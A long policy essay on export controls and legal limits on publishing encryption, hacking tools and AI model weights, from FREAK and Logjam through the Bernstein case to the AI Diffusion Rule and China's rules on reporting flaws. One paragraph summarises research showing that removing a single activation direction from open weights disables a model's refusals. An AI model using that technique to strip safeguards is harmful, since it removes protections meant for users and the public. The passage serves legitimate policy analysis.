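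Companies wanted each of these changes, and the FBI, the Justice Department and NSA generally opposed them. Officials never adopted the regular schedule of increases that the National Research Council had recommended. They raised the limit when commercial pressure became too strong to resist, and by then it was out of date.

### FREAK and Logjam

Programmers had built the weak "export-grade" options into the software that protects web traffic, and most of them left the options there after 2000 so that old browsers would still work. In March 2015 a team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at INRIA announced an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this. It works as follows:

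1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection with strong encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them, such as a public Wi-Fi point, changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug in the browser makes it accept the key.
4. The attacker splits the key into its two primes, and can then read or alter the traffic.

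Factoring a 512-bit key takes days on an ordinary server, but many websites reused the same key, so an attacker could factor it once in advance.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA, as did 26.3% of all servers offering secure connections and 9.6% of the million most popular websites. Within a week, website owners had cut the 36.7% to 6.5%. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, lists the NSA, White House and FBI tip-line websites among those at risk.

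Later that year many of the same researchers announced a second attack, Logjam. It targets the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key, which export rules had also limited to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the website signs its reply to the browser, but the signed part does not include whether the website is using the strong method or the weak one. An attacker can therefore pass off a weak reply as a strong one, even if the browser has no bug.

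Over 92% of the vulnerable websites used one of the same two large prime numbers. The researchers spent a week on calculations for each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections, and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates.

The 1990s rules were meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but 15 years after their repeal they were putting American users and government websites at risk. A limit on releasing model weights could do similar lasting harm if developers weakened their models to meet it and other companies built the weakened versions into their products.

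### How a compute limit ages

The nearest equivalent of key length for AI is training compute, measured in FLOP. A *compute threshold* is a limit on that number, such as the 10^26 FLOP in China's draft export rules. A regulator can estimate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. But developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the compute needed for a given ability falls.

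Suppose it halves every H months. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will then need only

10^26 × 2^(-t/H) FLOP

after t months. If H is 8 months, the requirement after two years (t = 24) is 10^26 × 2^(-3), or 1.25 × 10^25. A developer could then train an equally capable model with one eighth of the permitted compute, and the limit would not apply to it.

Estimates of H differ widely. Researchers usually look for later models that match an earlier one's test scores with less compute, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to check its other estimates. The results depend on which tests and models they choose. Ho and colleagues put H at about 8 months in 2024, with a likely range of roughly 5 to 14 months, which equals a 2.8-fold fall in required compute each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, while *The Closing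 Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

The table applies these rates to an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Fall in compute needed per year | H | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
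| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Even at the slowest rate, the limit is off by a factor of eight after three years. American officials left the 40-bit limit unchanged for more than four years. If they left a compute limit unchanged for four years, and H (the time in which the compute needed for a given ability halves) was 8 months, developers could reach the same ability with one sixty-fourth of the compute.

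The formula may overstate the problem for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from a few methods that help mainly in very large training runs. In that case, developers with little compute would benefit less than the averages suggest, and H would lengthen if the largest runs grew more slowly. However, the formula leaves out improvements that don't depend on training compute. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and distillation lets them copy much of a stronger model's ability with little compute.

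The compute used to train the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, so a developer that now trains with 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in about 17 months. A fixed limit therefore covers more and more of the leading companies' models, while smaller developers reach the level of ability that originally caused concern while staying well below the limit.

Officials had to raise the encryption limit to keep it useful, and exporters lobbied for each increase. Officials would have to lower a compute limit to keep it useful, and each reduction would cover more companies and universities that had been free to publish and would have good reason to object. *The Closing Window* describes the end point: if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could no longer control such models by limiting compute.

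## When publishing counts as exporting, and when it is protected speech

A limit on key length or training compute is simplest to apply when a company ships a product to a known customer. A file on a public website has no price and no particular destination, so a government that wants to require a licence for it has to treat open publication as a kind of export. The government may also have to defend the licence requirement in court against the claim that publishing code is speech. American officials and judges have dealt with both problems the longest, mostly in disputes over encryption.

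### The published exclusion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US licensing rules for dual-use goods. It can require a licence only for items that the regulations cover. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the exclusions. Section 734.3 excludes printed books, newspapers, maps and sheet music, among other things. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified software and technology that is *published*, meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website, handing it out at an open conference, or sending it to a journal in the hope of publication all count as publishing.

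Under the exclusion, a company may need a licence to email a controlled program to one customer in India, but it doesn't need one to post the same program where anyone, including that customer, can download it. The exclusion makes sense for information already in libraries, since a licence could no longer keep it from anyone. But it also covers first publication, which nobody can undo. The State Department has read its own weapons rules more strictly. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, which shares gun files, that the group needed approval before posting them.

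Open-weight models fit the exclusion well, though some licences raise a doubt because they forbid certain uses or require very large companies to get separate permission. A ban on some uses doesn't stop people from passing the file on, so the model probably still counts as published. A developer that let only approved applicants download the weights, and forbade them to share copies, would have a much weaker claim to the exclusion.

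Section 734.8 adds an exclusion for the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Researchers lose it for as long as they accept limits on publication. They can still voluntarily submit their work for government review without losing it, provided they publish in line with the outcome. Without the review provision, a scientist who showed a paper to officials, as cryptographers showed theirs to NSA in the 1980s, might have had fewer rights than one who showed it to nobody.

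### The exception for encryption

BIS makes two exceptions to the published exclusion, one for files ready to feed into a machine that makes gun parts and one for encryption software. Under section 734.17, posting encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach is an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer.

Another part of the regulations, BIS's *Encryption items*, reverses most of this. It exempts publicly available encryption source code and the *object code* made from it, the version a computer runs. Until March 2021, the code qualified only if its publisher emailed its web address to BIS and NSA. That requirement now applies only to "non-standard cryptography", roughly methods that are proprietary or unpublished. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the change a subtle but important win for free speech. The Linux Foundation,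 which supports open-source projects, tells developers to check that their code is public and that, if it uses non-standard cryptography, they have sent the email.

For about two decades, American developers could publish strong encryption code as long as they told officials where to find it. Officials could study the code but could not delay or block its publication. A similar rule for model weights would be easy to follow, but it would protect the public only if officials received notice early enough to test the model and had some power to act on what they found.

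### The Wassenaar note and the 2020 control on map software

Export controls work poorly if countries draw the line in different places, so 42 states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its General Software Note, which applies across the lists, exempts software "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on without restriction. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The note also exempts programs that shops sell to the general public and that buyers can install without much help. When the members tightened the rules for mass-market encryption in 1998, they kept the exemption for public-domain software. The United States continued to demand notice of published encryption code, which the agreement does not require.

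A Wassenaar member that wanted to control open weights would have to persuade the other members to change the note or act alone. If it acted alone, its developers would face a rule that their competitors in other member states did not. China is not a member and has its own public-domain exclusion.

The United States did act alone on one kind of AI software. In January 2020 BIS began to require a licence, for every country except Canada, to export certain programs that train a neural network to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. An intelligence service could use such a program to search thousands of pictures for vehicles or missile launchers. The control covered only programs that did all of the following:

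- gave the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object in the images;
- adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
- trained a deep neural network on them;
- used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotation pattern.

BIS placed the software in a temporary series of control numbers, which it uses for items it wants to restrict while it decides on a permanent category, and renewed the control in 2021 and 2022. The exclusion for published software still applied, so a university laboratory could post a program with all four functions without the licence that a company needed to sell one to a foreign mapping firm. Because the definition was narrow, a developer could also avoid the control by leaving out one function, such as the graphical interface.

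### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created control number 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure China would propose in 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

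The control worked as follows:

1. A developer needed a licence to send the weights to any country in the world, or to move them between users within a foreign country.
2. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, officials would presume approval for 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and would presume refusal for the rest.
3. Companies with headquarters in those places could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met security requirements, as the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a database of AI laws, shows.
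4. The control also reached weights that foreign companies made abroad, if they had trained the model on advanced chips that were themselves subject to US rules.

Officials were mainly worried about theft. They reasoned that every copy of the weights on a foreign server gave spies another target, even if the customer was honest and the host country was an ally.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assured developers that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights in any way. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open one, so the limit would have risen as open models improved. This kept the limit from becoming outdated, but it gave foreign developers influence over American controls. If a Chinese company had published a model trained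 with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have argued for the right to export closed models up to that level.

A developer could therefore avoid needing a licence by giving the weights to everyone, including the governments officials feared most. Few companies would have given away one of their most expensive models to avoid applying for a licence, so the loophole probably mattered little. Still, it shows that BIS was guarding American companies' secrets more than it was limiting what the public could have.

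*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on release policies, quotes BIS's reason for the exemption: the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". By saying "currently", BIS presented the exemption as a judgement about risks and benefits that later officials could reverse if models became more dangerous.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had only issued a press release. The department had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so the rule remained legally in effect. GAO concluded that the decision not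 to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury takes this to mean that companies have no legally valid excuse for not complying. The section on foreign-made weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026.

US officials do not enforce the worldwide licence requirement for closed weights, and the United States has never had one for open weights. But BIS wrote the exclusion for published material and could narrow it again without a vote in Congress, as it did for gun files in January 2020. A developer that objected would probably have to rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

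### Karn: the book and the diskette

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes many pages of encryption source code. Officials replied that he didn't need a licence because the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a diskette with the same code, and they classed it as a munition, noting that it had a separate file for each cipher, which a programmer could easily turn into a working program.

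Karn sued in 1995 and lost the following March. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech. He found that officials had restricted the diskette because people could use it to encrypt messages, not because of the ideas it contained, and he held that this justified the restriction. He also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to classify an item as a munition. An appeals court sent the case back in January 1997, after President Clinton had moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. Looser rules in 2000 ended the dispute before any court ruled again.

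The distinction between printed and electronic code had some practical basis, since a foreigner who bought the book would have to type in the code, which took time and introduced errors. In 1997 volunteers showed how small this obstacle was. They carried the source code of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, out of the United States as printed books, then scanned more than 6,000 pages in Europe to rebuild it.

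BIS still treats a printed book of encryption code as outside the regulations, while the same code on a disk falls under them unless it meets the conditions for public source code. Nobody could use the printed-book rule to export a large AI model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights, printed at two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page, would fill 400 million pages.

### Bernstein: a licence without limits

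As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to show that a little extra code could turn a hash function, a scrambling method that people could export freely, into an encryption system, whose export was restricted. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the academic paper describing it, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in the legal publication Lawfare.

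Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version in 1997. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. She found three faults in the rule:

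- Officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion.
- They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline.
- An author who lost had no meaningful way to challenge the decision in court.

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. It covered source code that scientists used to communicate, and she left open whether object code or other software had the same protection. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a means of controlling a computer, so exporting it was an act like exporting a machine.

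The ruling stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so later courts do not have to follow it. The administration had announced two weeks earlier that it would drop most limits on encryption, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein sued again over the new rules, but a judge dismissed that case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to act against him.

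### Junger and Corley: expression and device

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland and wanted to put some encryption programs on his website for his students. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for an electronic copy. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is essentially functional and only occasionally conveys ideas. On 4 April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

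The Junger court held that *intermediate scrutiny* applies when the government restricts code because of what the code does. Under this test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Judges usually apply a more demanding test, *strict scrutiny*, to laws that target the content of speech. It requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means, and most laws fail it. The court did not strike down the licence rule, but sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider the rules of January 2000. Junger never got a ruling on whether the old rules had been constitutional.

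The next case concerned DeCSS, a short program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*, in November 1999. Eight film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. The trial judge ordered Corley to remove the program and not to link knowingly to other copies.

On 28 November 2001 the appeals court upheld the order. It went further than any earlier court in accepting that code is speech, saying that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But the judges held that a program's capacity to make a computer do something, without anyone understanding or agreeing with the code, is not speech. They likened DeCSS to a skeleton key. Because the order targeted that capacity, it passed intermediate scrutiny even though it also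 stopped Corley from communicating with other programmers. He did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the decision still stands.

Bernstein and Corley are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the procedure mattered as much as the status of the code. In Bernstein, Judge Fletcher was considering a licensing system that let officials refuse whatever they liked, while Corley faced a ban that Congress had written in advance and a judge had applied. Clinton's officials understood by 1996 that the code's function mattered, and the encryption regulations still state that officials control the software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value.

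EFF, which backed Bernstein's case, argued in June 2026 that its 1990s slogan "code is speech" also applies to restrictions on AI models. The slogan is accurate but often taken too far. *The Open Weight Paradox*, for example, maintains that courts apply strict scrutiny to restraints on publishing code, but the judges in Junger and Corley chose a weaker test.

### The argument that weights are speech

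A developer that challenged a release cap would probably argue along these lines:

1. Creating and sharing information is speech, even if the information is technical.
2. A file can be speech although people need a machine to understand it.
3. Weights convey information to the people who study them.
4. So a rule against publishing weights without a licence is a prior restraint on speech.
5. Courts allow prior restraints only in rare cases, so they would strike down almost any such rule.

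Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied it even to pharmacies' records of which drugs doctors prescribe. The second premise follows from the remark about the novel in ones and zeros, and from the protection that films and recordings already have. But a model differs from a music file, which produces the same song every time and so just stores something a person composed. A model produces a different answer to each question, and nobody has decided in advance what it will be.

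Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Rozenshtein argues that weights are instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which programmers write partly for each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* concludes that weights generally express nothing. Nobody writes the weights, and the developer could not explain what most of them do.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that each one's refusals of harmful requests depended on a single direction in its internal activity. When they removed that direction from the weights, the model rarely refused. Outside researchers could not have done this with a model whose weights were secret. Supporters and opponents of restricting publication can both cite the finding, because the researchers learned something about how models work and also showed a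 cheap way to disable their safeguards.

An object does not become speech because people can learn from studying it. A biologist can learn a lot from a virus sample, but nobody thinks that mailing the sample to a colleague is expression. The developer's best reply is that weights are numbers, and people do publish tables of numbers to inform each other. The government's own rules support this reply. Section 734.7 includes a "computer-readable dataset" among the representations of knowledge that an author may submit for publication. Entry 4E091 puts weights in category E, *technology*, which the regulations define as information, while programs belong in category D. If the government argued in court that weights convey nothing, it would have to explain why BIS had classed them as information.

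Some writers avoid the question of who reads weights by starting from a model's output. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore "pure speech" that deserves strict scrutiny, though it concedes that this is contestable. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, relies on the public's right to receive information and a developer's right to editorial control. The editorial control argument seems stronger for choices a developer makes on purpose, such as which topics a model will discuss, than for billions of weights that no one chose.

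The right to receive information does not depend on whether weights have an author, and it fits what users lose when a release is blocked. But it would apply equally to a hosted model, and a government could answer that people can still get the same information from one. Users would lose privacy and the freedom to alter the model, which are real losses, but mostly of a tool rather than of information.

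Even if a court accepted the third premise, the government would argue, as the studios did about DeCSS, that it restricts weights because of what they do. This argument is stronger if officials fear that a model will break into computer networks, because the program itself would do the harm, which makes the skeleton key a good comparison. It is weaker if they fear that the model will teach someone to make a pathogen, because a person would have to read the answer and follow it, so restricting the weights is closer to banning a manual. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, but it used a more demanding test than the one in Corley because the law depended on what the speaker said. Officials would therefore find a cap easier to defend if they based it on hacking ability than on knowledge of biology.

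The argument's last step is weaker than it looks, because judges apply intermediate scrutiny to most restraints on code. Under a 1994 Supreme Court ruling, the government would still have to show that the harm was real, "not merely conjectural," and that the cap would reduce it. That could be difficult if foreign developers had already published models of similar ability. A court would probably give model weights some protection, but less than source code, and uphold a narrow cap on models with a proven dangerous ability.

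Judges have started to rule on other kinds of AI speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In March 2026 a California court refused to block a state law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the judge found the law likely to be constitutional because the disclosures were commercial speech, which gets less protection. Neither ruling decides whether a state may stop a developer from publishing weights.

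### Building a licence that could survive

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, 28 October), thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because unnecessary protections would only add some work, whereas without them the government could lose the whole system when it is most needed if courts decide that weights are speech.

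The protections that American courts expect go back to *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such boards only if they decided quickly, if a court could promptly review a refusal, and if the censor had to go to court and prove its case. Judge Fletcher measured the encryption rules against these requirements. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose much the same for AI and add clear standards for refusing a licence. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, so they too would want safeguards whether or not the First Amendment protects weights.

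American export licensing falls well short of this list, as a comparison with today's rules for encryption shows.

| Safeguard | Current US export licensing |
|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials judge each case by whether the export is consistent with national security and foreign policy |
| Prompt decision | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president |
| Review by a court | Congress has exempted export decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim |
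| Burden of proof on the government | The applicant has to make its case |

The wording on national security and foreign policy is almost the same as what Judge Fletcher found too vague in 1999. BIS never had to fix it, because it stopped requiring licences for public source code before a higher court could rule. Since then the published exclusion has kept most disputes over open software out of court. A Harvard Law Review blog essay of June 2026 describes the exclusion as writing First Amendment values into the regulations. If BIS removed the exclusion for open weights and kept the rest of its procedures, it would face the constitutional challenge it avoided in 2000.

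Some of the safeguards would be harder to provide for AI models than for films. A judge can watch a film in two hours, but a court reviewing a refused model would need test results that the government might want to keep secret, since they could show attackers what the model can do. A quick decision is also difficult if testing takes weeks. The government could partly solve this by publishing in advance which tests it uses and what score triggers a refusal. A developer could then run most of the tests itself before applying, as exporters in the 1990s could check the length of their own encryption keys.

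## Offensive capability as the trigger: hacking tools and software flaws

A *trigger* is the event or capability that leads a state to impose a restraint. Governments have rarely published a specific threshold, such as a test score that leads to a refusal, so developers often can't know in advance what to avoid. Outsiders usually have to infer the trigger from what happened shortly before the restraint.

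Officials may respond to a *demonstrated capability*, when someone shows what a program can do before anyone has used it to do harm, or to an *incident*, when someone has done harm with it and the public has found out. They may also respond to a *rival's gain*, when they expect a foreign government to benefit from a program or the knowledge behind it. The NSA's concern about cryptography papers in the 1970s was mostly about a rival's gain.

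Officials who restrict software because of what it can do can act before anyone is harmed, but they have to rely on tests of its capabilities. If they wait for an incident, they have evidence of harm, but copies of the software may already have spread widely. Officials who restrict software because a rival could benefit from it need neither test results nor an incident, so their decisions are the hardest for outsiders to check.

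Software for breaking into computers is useful for comparing these triggers because police forces, spies and criminals all use it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an intruder can use, and an *exploit* is code that uses it. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can use before the program's maker has issued a fix. Capability is easy to demonstrate because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a demonstration alone has seldom led officials to act. American programmers have published Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits, since 2003, and the US government has never required them to get a licence for it.

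### Spyware scandals and the 2013 control

In the early 2010s, several Western companies sold governments tools to spy on people through their phones and computers. Gamma International, based in Britain and Germany, sold its FinFisher programs only to police and intelligence agencies. One of them, FinSpy, could intercept email, instant messages and internet calls, according to *Shedding Light on the Surveillance Industry* by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that did much to expose the trade. After the Arab Spring protests of 2011, researchers and journalists linked products from Gamma, the French firm Amesys and the Italian firm Hacking Team to human rights abuses. A campaign for export controls followed, according to an essay in Lawfare.

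France and Britain had faced particular criticism for allowing such sales. Each proposed a new control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its members adopted both in December 2013, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The French control covered a narrow set of systems for monitoring internet traffic and caused little dispute. The British proposal was aimed at "offensive cyber tools", as Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* recorded at the time. The members settled on the term *intrusion software*, which had two conditions:

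- The developers had specially designed or modified the program to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protections on a computer or other networked device.
- The program extracted or altered data, or it changed the normal path of another program so that the device would carry out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the products that operators use to create, deliver, run or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop such software. They did not control the software itself. If they had, anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would have been an exporter. The control on technical information caused most of the trouble.

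### The researchers' objection

Each Wassenaar member has to write the agreed controls into its own law. BIS published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015), on 20 May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence to send covered items to any country except Canada. The draft covered penetration-testing products, which security staff use to attack their own networks and find weak points, and proprietary research on flaws and how to exploit them. Officials would have refused licences by default for anything with zero-day or rootkit capability (a rootkit is a program that hides an intruder's presence).

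To prove a suspected flaw in a foreign company's router, a researcher in Texas might write an exploit that gets past the router's protections and makes it run her instructions. The exploit would meet both conditions for intrusion software. Explaining to the company's engineers how it works would mean sharing technical information for developing intrusion software, so she would need a licence before she could help them fix their product. Commenters gave BIS examples of this kind, according to Learn Export Compliance, a site about export rules. She might need another licence to discuss the exploit with a foreign colleague in her own office.

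Under the exclusion for published material, she could have avoided the licence by posting her exploit on a public website, where attackers could use it before the company had a fix.

BIS had foreseen some of this and asked companies in its draft whether the rule would harm their legitimate research. The agency received almost 300 comments. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the language was vague and overbroad and would damage American defenders (Bratus 2015). The joint comments from EFF (2015) and other civil-society groups carried particular weight because these groups were familiar with the human rights concerns that had led France and Britain to propose the control.

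On 5 July 2015, two weeks before the deadline for comments on the draft rule, an intruder put about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files online. They showed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan, according to Maurer (2016). The leak gave campaigners strong evidence that the trade needed control, but it did not save the draft. The evidence concerned a few companies that sold to abusive governments, while the draft would have burdened thousands of people who did not. By September, *Pardon the "Intrusion"* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015) was describing how security firms' objections had defeated it.

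### The 2017 amendments and the American exception

American officials decided that redrafting their own rule would not be enough, because the fault lay in the wording the Wassenaar members had agreed. They renegotiated it in 2016 and 2017. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists the three main changes, which the members published in December 2017:

1. The control on products now covered "command and control" of intrusion software, a phrase that describes what an attacker does with infected machines. The earlier wording, "operation" and "communication", had described many ordinary security products too.
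2. The control on technical information no longer applied to *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. It also no longer applied to *cyber incident response*, the exchange of information needed to deal with an attack.
3. Products that only deliver software updates, with the owner's permission, fell outside the control.

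The technique that defined intrusion software stayed the same. Negotiators made room for defenders by adding the purpose of the exchange to the test.

BIS issued its rule on 21 October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and the rule took effect in early 2022. BIS created an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets exporters send controlled tools to most of the world without applying for a licence. Whether they can use it depends mainly on the recipient.

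| Recipient of a controlled hacking tool | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | Yes |
| A government body in a country on US lists of concern, such as China, Russia or Saudi Arabia | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private company in China, Russia or certain other countries | Yes, unless it is a US subsidiary, bank, insurer or medical institution, or the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
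| Most others | No |
| Anyone who the exporter has reason to know will break into systems without the owner's permission | Yes |

BIS estimated that the rule would cost industry only $2,520 a year, based on 170 extra licence applications at 29.6 minutes each, or 84 hours of work. But it had no export figures for the new categories and extrapolated from general statistics on telecoms and computing. The estimate also leaves out the time a company spends working out whether it needs to apply. The law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), expected this to take considerable time, because the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each transaction that only a narrow subset of exports would benefit. Unlike large security companies, independent researchers probably can't afford lawyers to classify their customers.

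The rule does not cover published software and information, so Metasploit's developers could continue as before. It applies to companies that sell secret tools to chosen customers, as Gamma and Hacking Team did. It would not cover an open-weight model with the same abilities.

European officials were meanwhile considering broader controls on surveillance technology, which the European Parliament and campaign groups had been pushing for since 2011. SIPRI (2018), a Swedish peace research institute, reported that European exporters also warned of confusing language and unintended side effects.

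### Israel's shorter list

Israel's Defence Ministry licenses exports of hacking tools and keeps a list of countries to which companies may sell. In November 2021 it cut the list from 102 countries to 37, according to *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021). The remaining countries were mostly in western Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. The ministry removed Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. Reporters had named all four as customers of NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, which can take over a phone and read its contents.

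Before the cut, Citizen Lab had been linking Pegasus to attacks on dissidents since 2016, without much visible effect on Israeli policy. In July 2021 journalists in several countries published a joint investigation into its use against reporters, officials and activists, which prompted Israel to review its export policy, according to DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer*. In early November the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its trade blacklist. Orbach could not establish whether the ministry knew the blacklisting was coming when it shortened its own list.

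NSO maintained that it sold only to countries the ministry had approved. If so, the ministry already knew who the customers were and learned little about the trade from the investigation that it could not have found out itself. But allowing the sales to continue became more damaging to Israel once they had embarrassed the government and angered its main ally. An incident can therefore prompt restrictions long after officials have the facts, and the harm that leads them to act may be diplomatic.

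Offensive tools brought in perhaps $1 billion of the Israeli cybersecurity industry's $10 billion in annual revenue. Industry insiders called the shorter list of export destinations a "major blow", according to Israel Hayom's *Israel to limit sale of cyber technology to dozens of countries* (2021). In August 2022 NSO announced that it would replace its chief executive, let go of about 100 employees and focus on customers in NATO countries. The company was also dealing with the American blacklisting, lawsuits and bad publicity, so nobody can say how much of this the shorter list caused.

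Israel already licensed sales of hacking tools, so it could restrict them by removing countries from the list of permitted destinations. It did not have to define a hacking technique precisely enough to avoid restricting defenders. This worked quickly because a small number of firms sold expensive products to governments, and secrecy was part of what the customers paid for. The ministry could not have used a list of countries to restrain a firm that posted its tools on the internet.

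### China's rule on reporting flaws

China restricted the sharing of knowledge about software flaws, even before anyone had turned it into a tool. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security stopped Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where competitors win large prizes for breaking into common products and the makers then repair the flaws. That year the head of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, called vulnerabilities strategic resources that "should stay in China". *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces the rules that took effect on 1 September 2021 to this attitude. The Chinese state acted because a rival stood to gain from knowledge of the flaws and because it expected to gain from that knowledge itself.

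The main provisions, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* and a summary by two lawyers, Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, are as follows:

- A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.
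- Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they think early publication necessary, they must assess the case with the maker and report it to the ministries.
- They may not publish tools made for attacking networks, or exaggerate the danger of a flaw.
- They may not give unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker.
- During major national events they need the Ministry of Public Security's approval to publish any flaw.

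A company that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $80,000. Researchers and reporting platforms face smaller fines, but officials can also close their websites or revoke their business licences.

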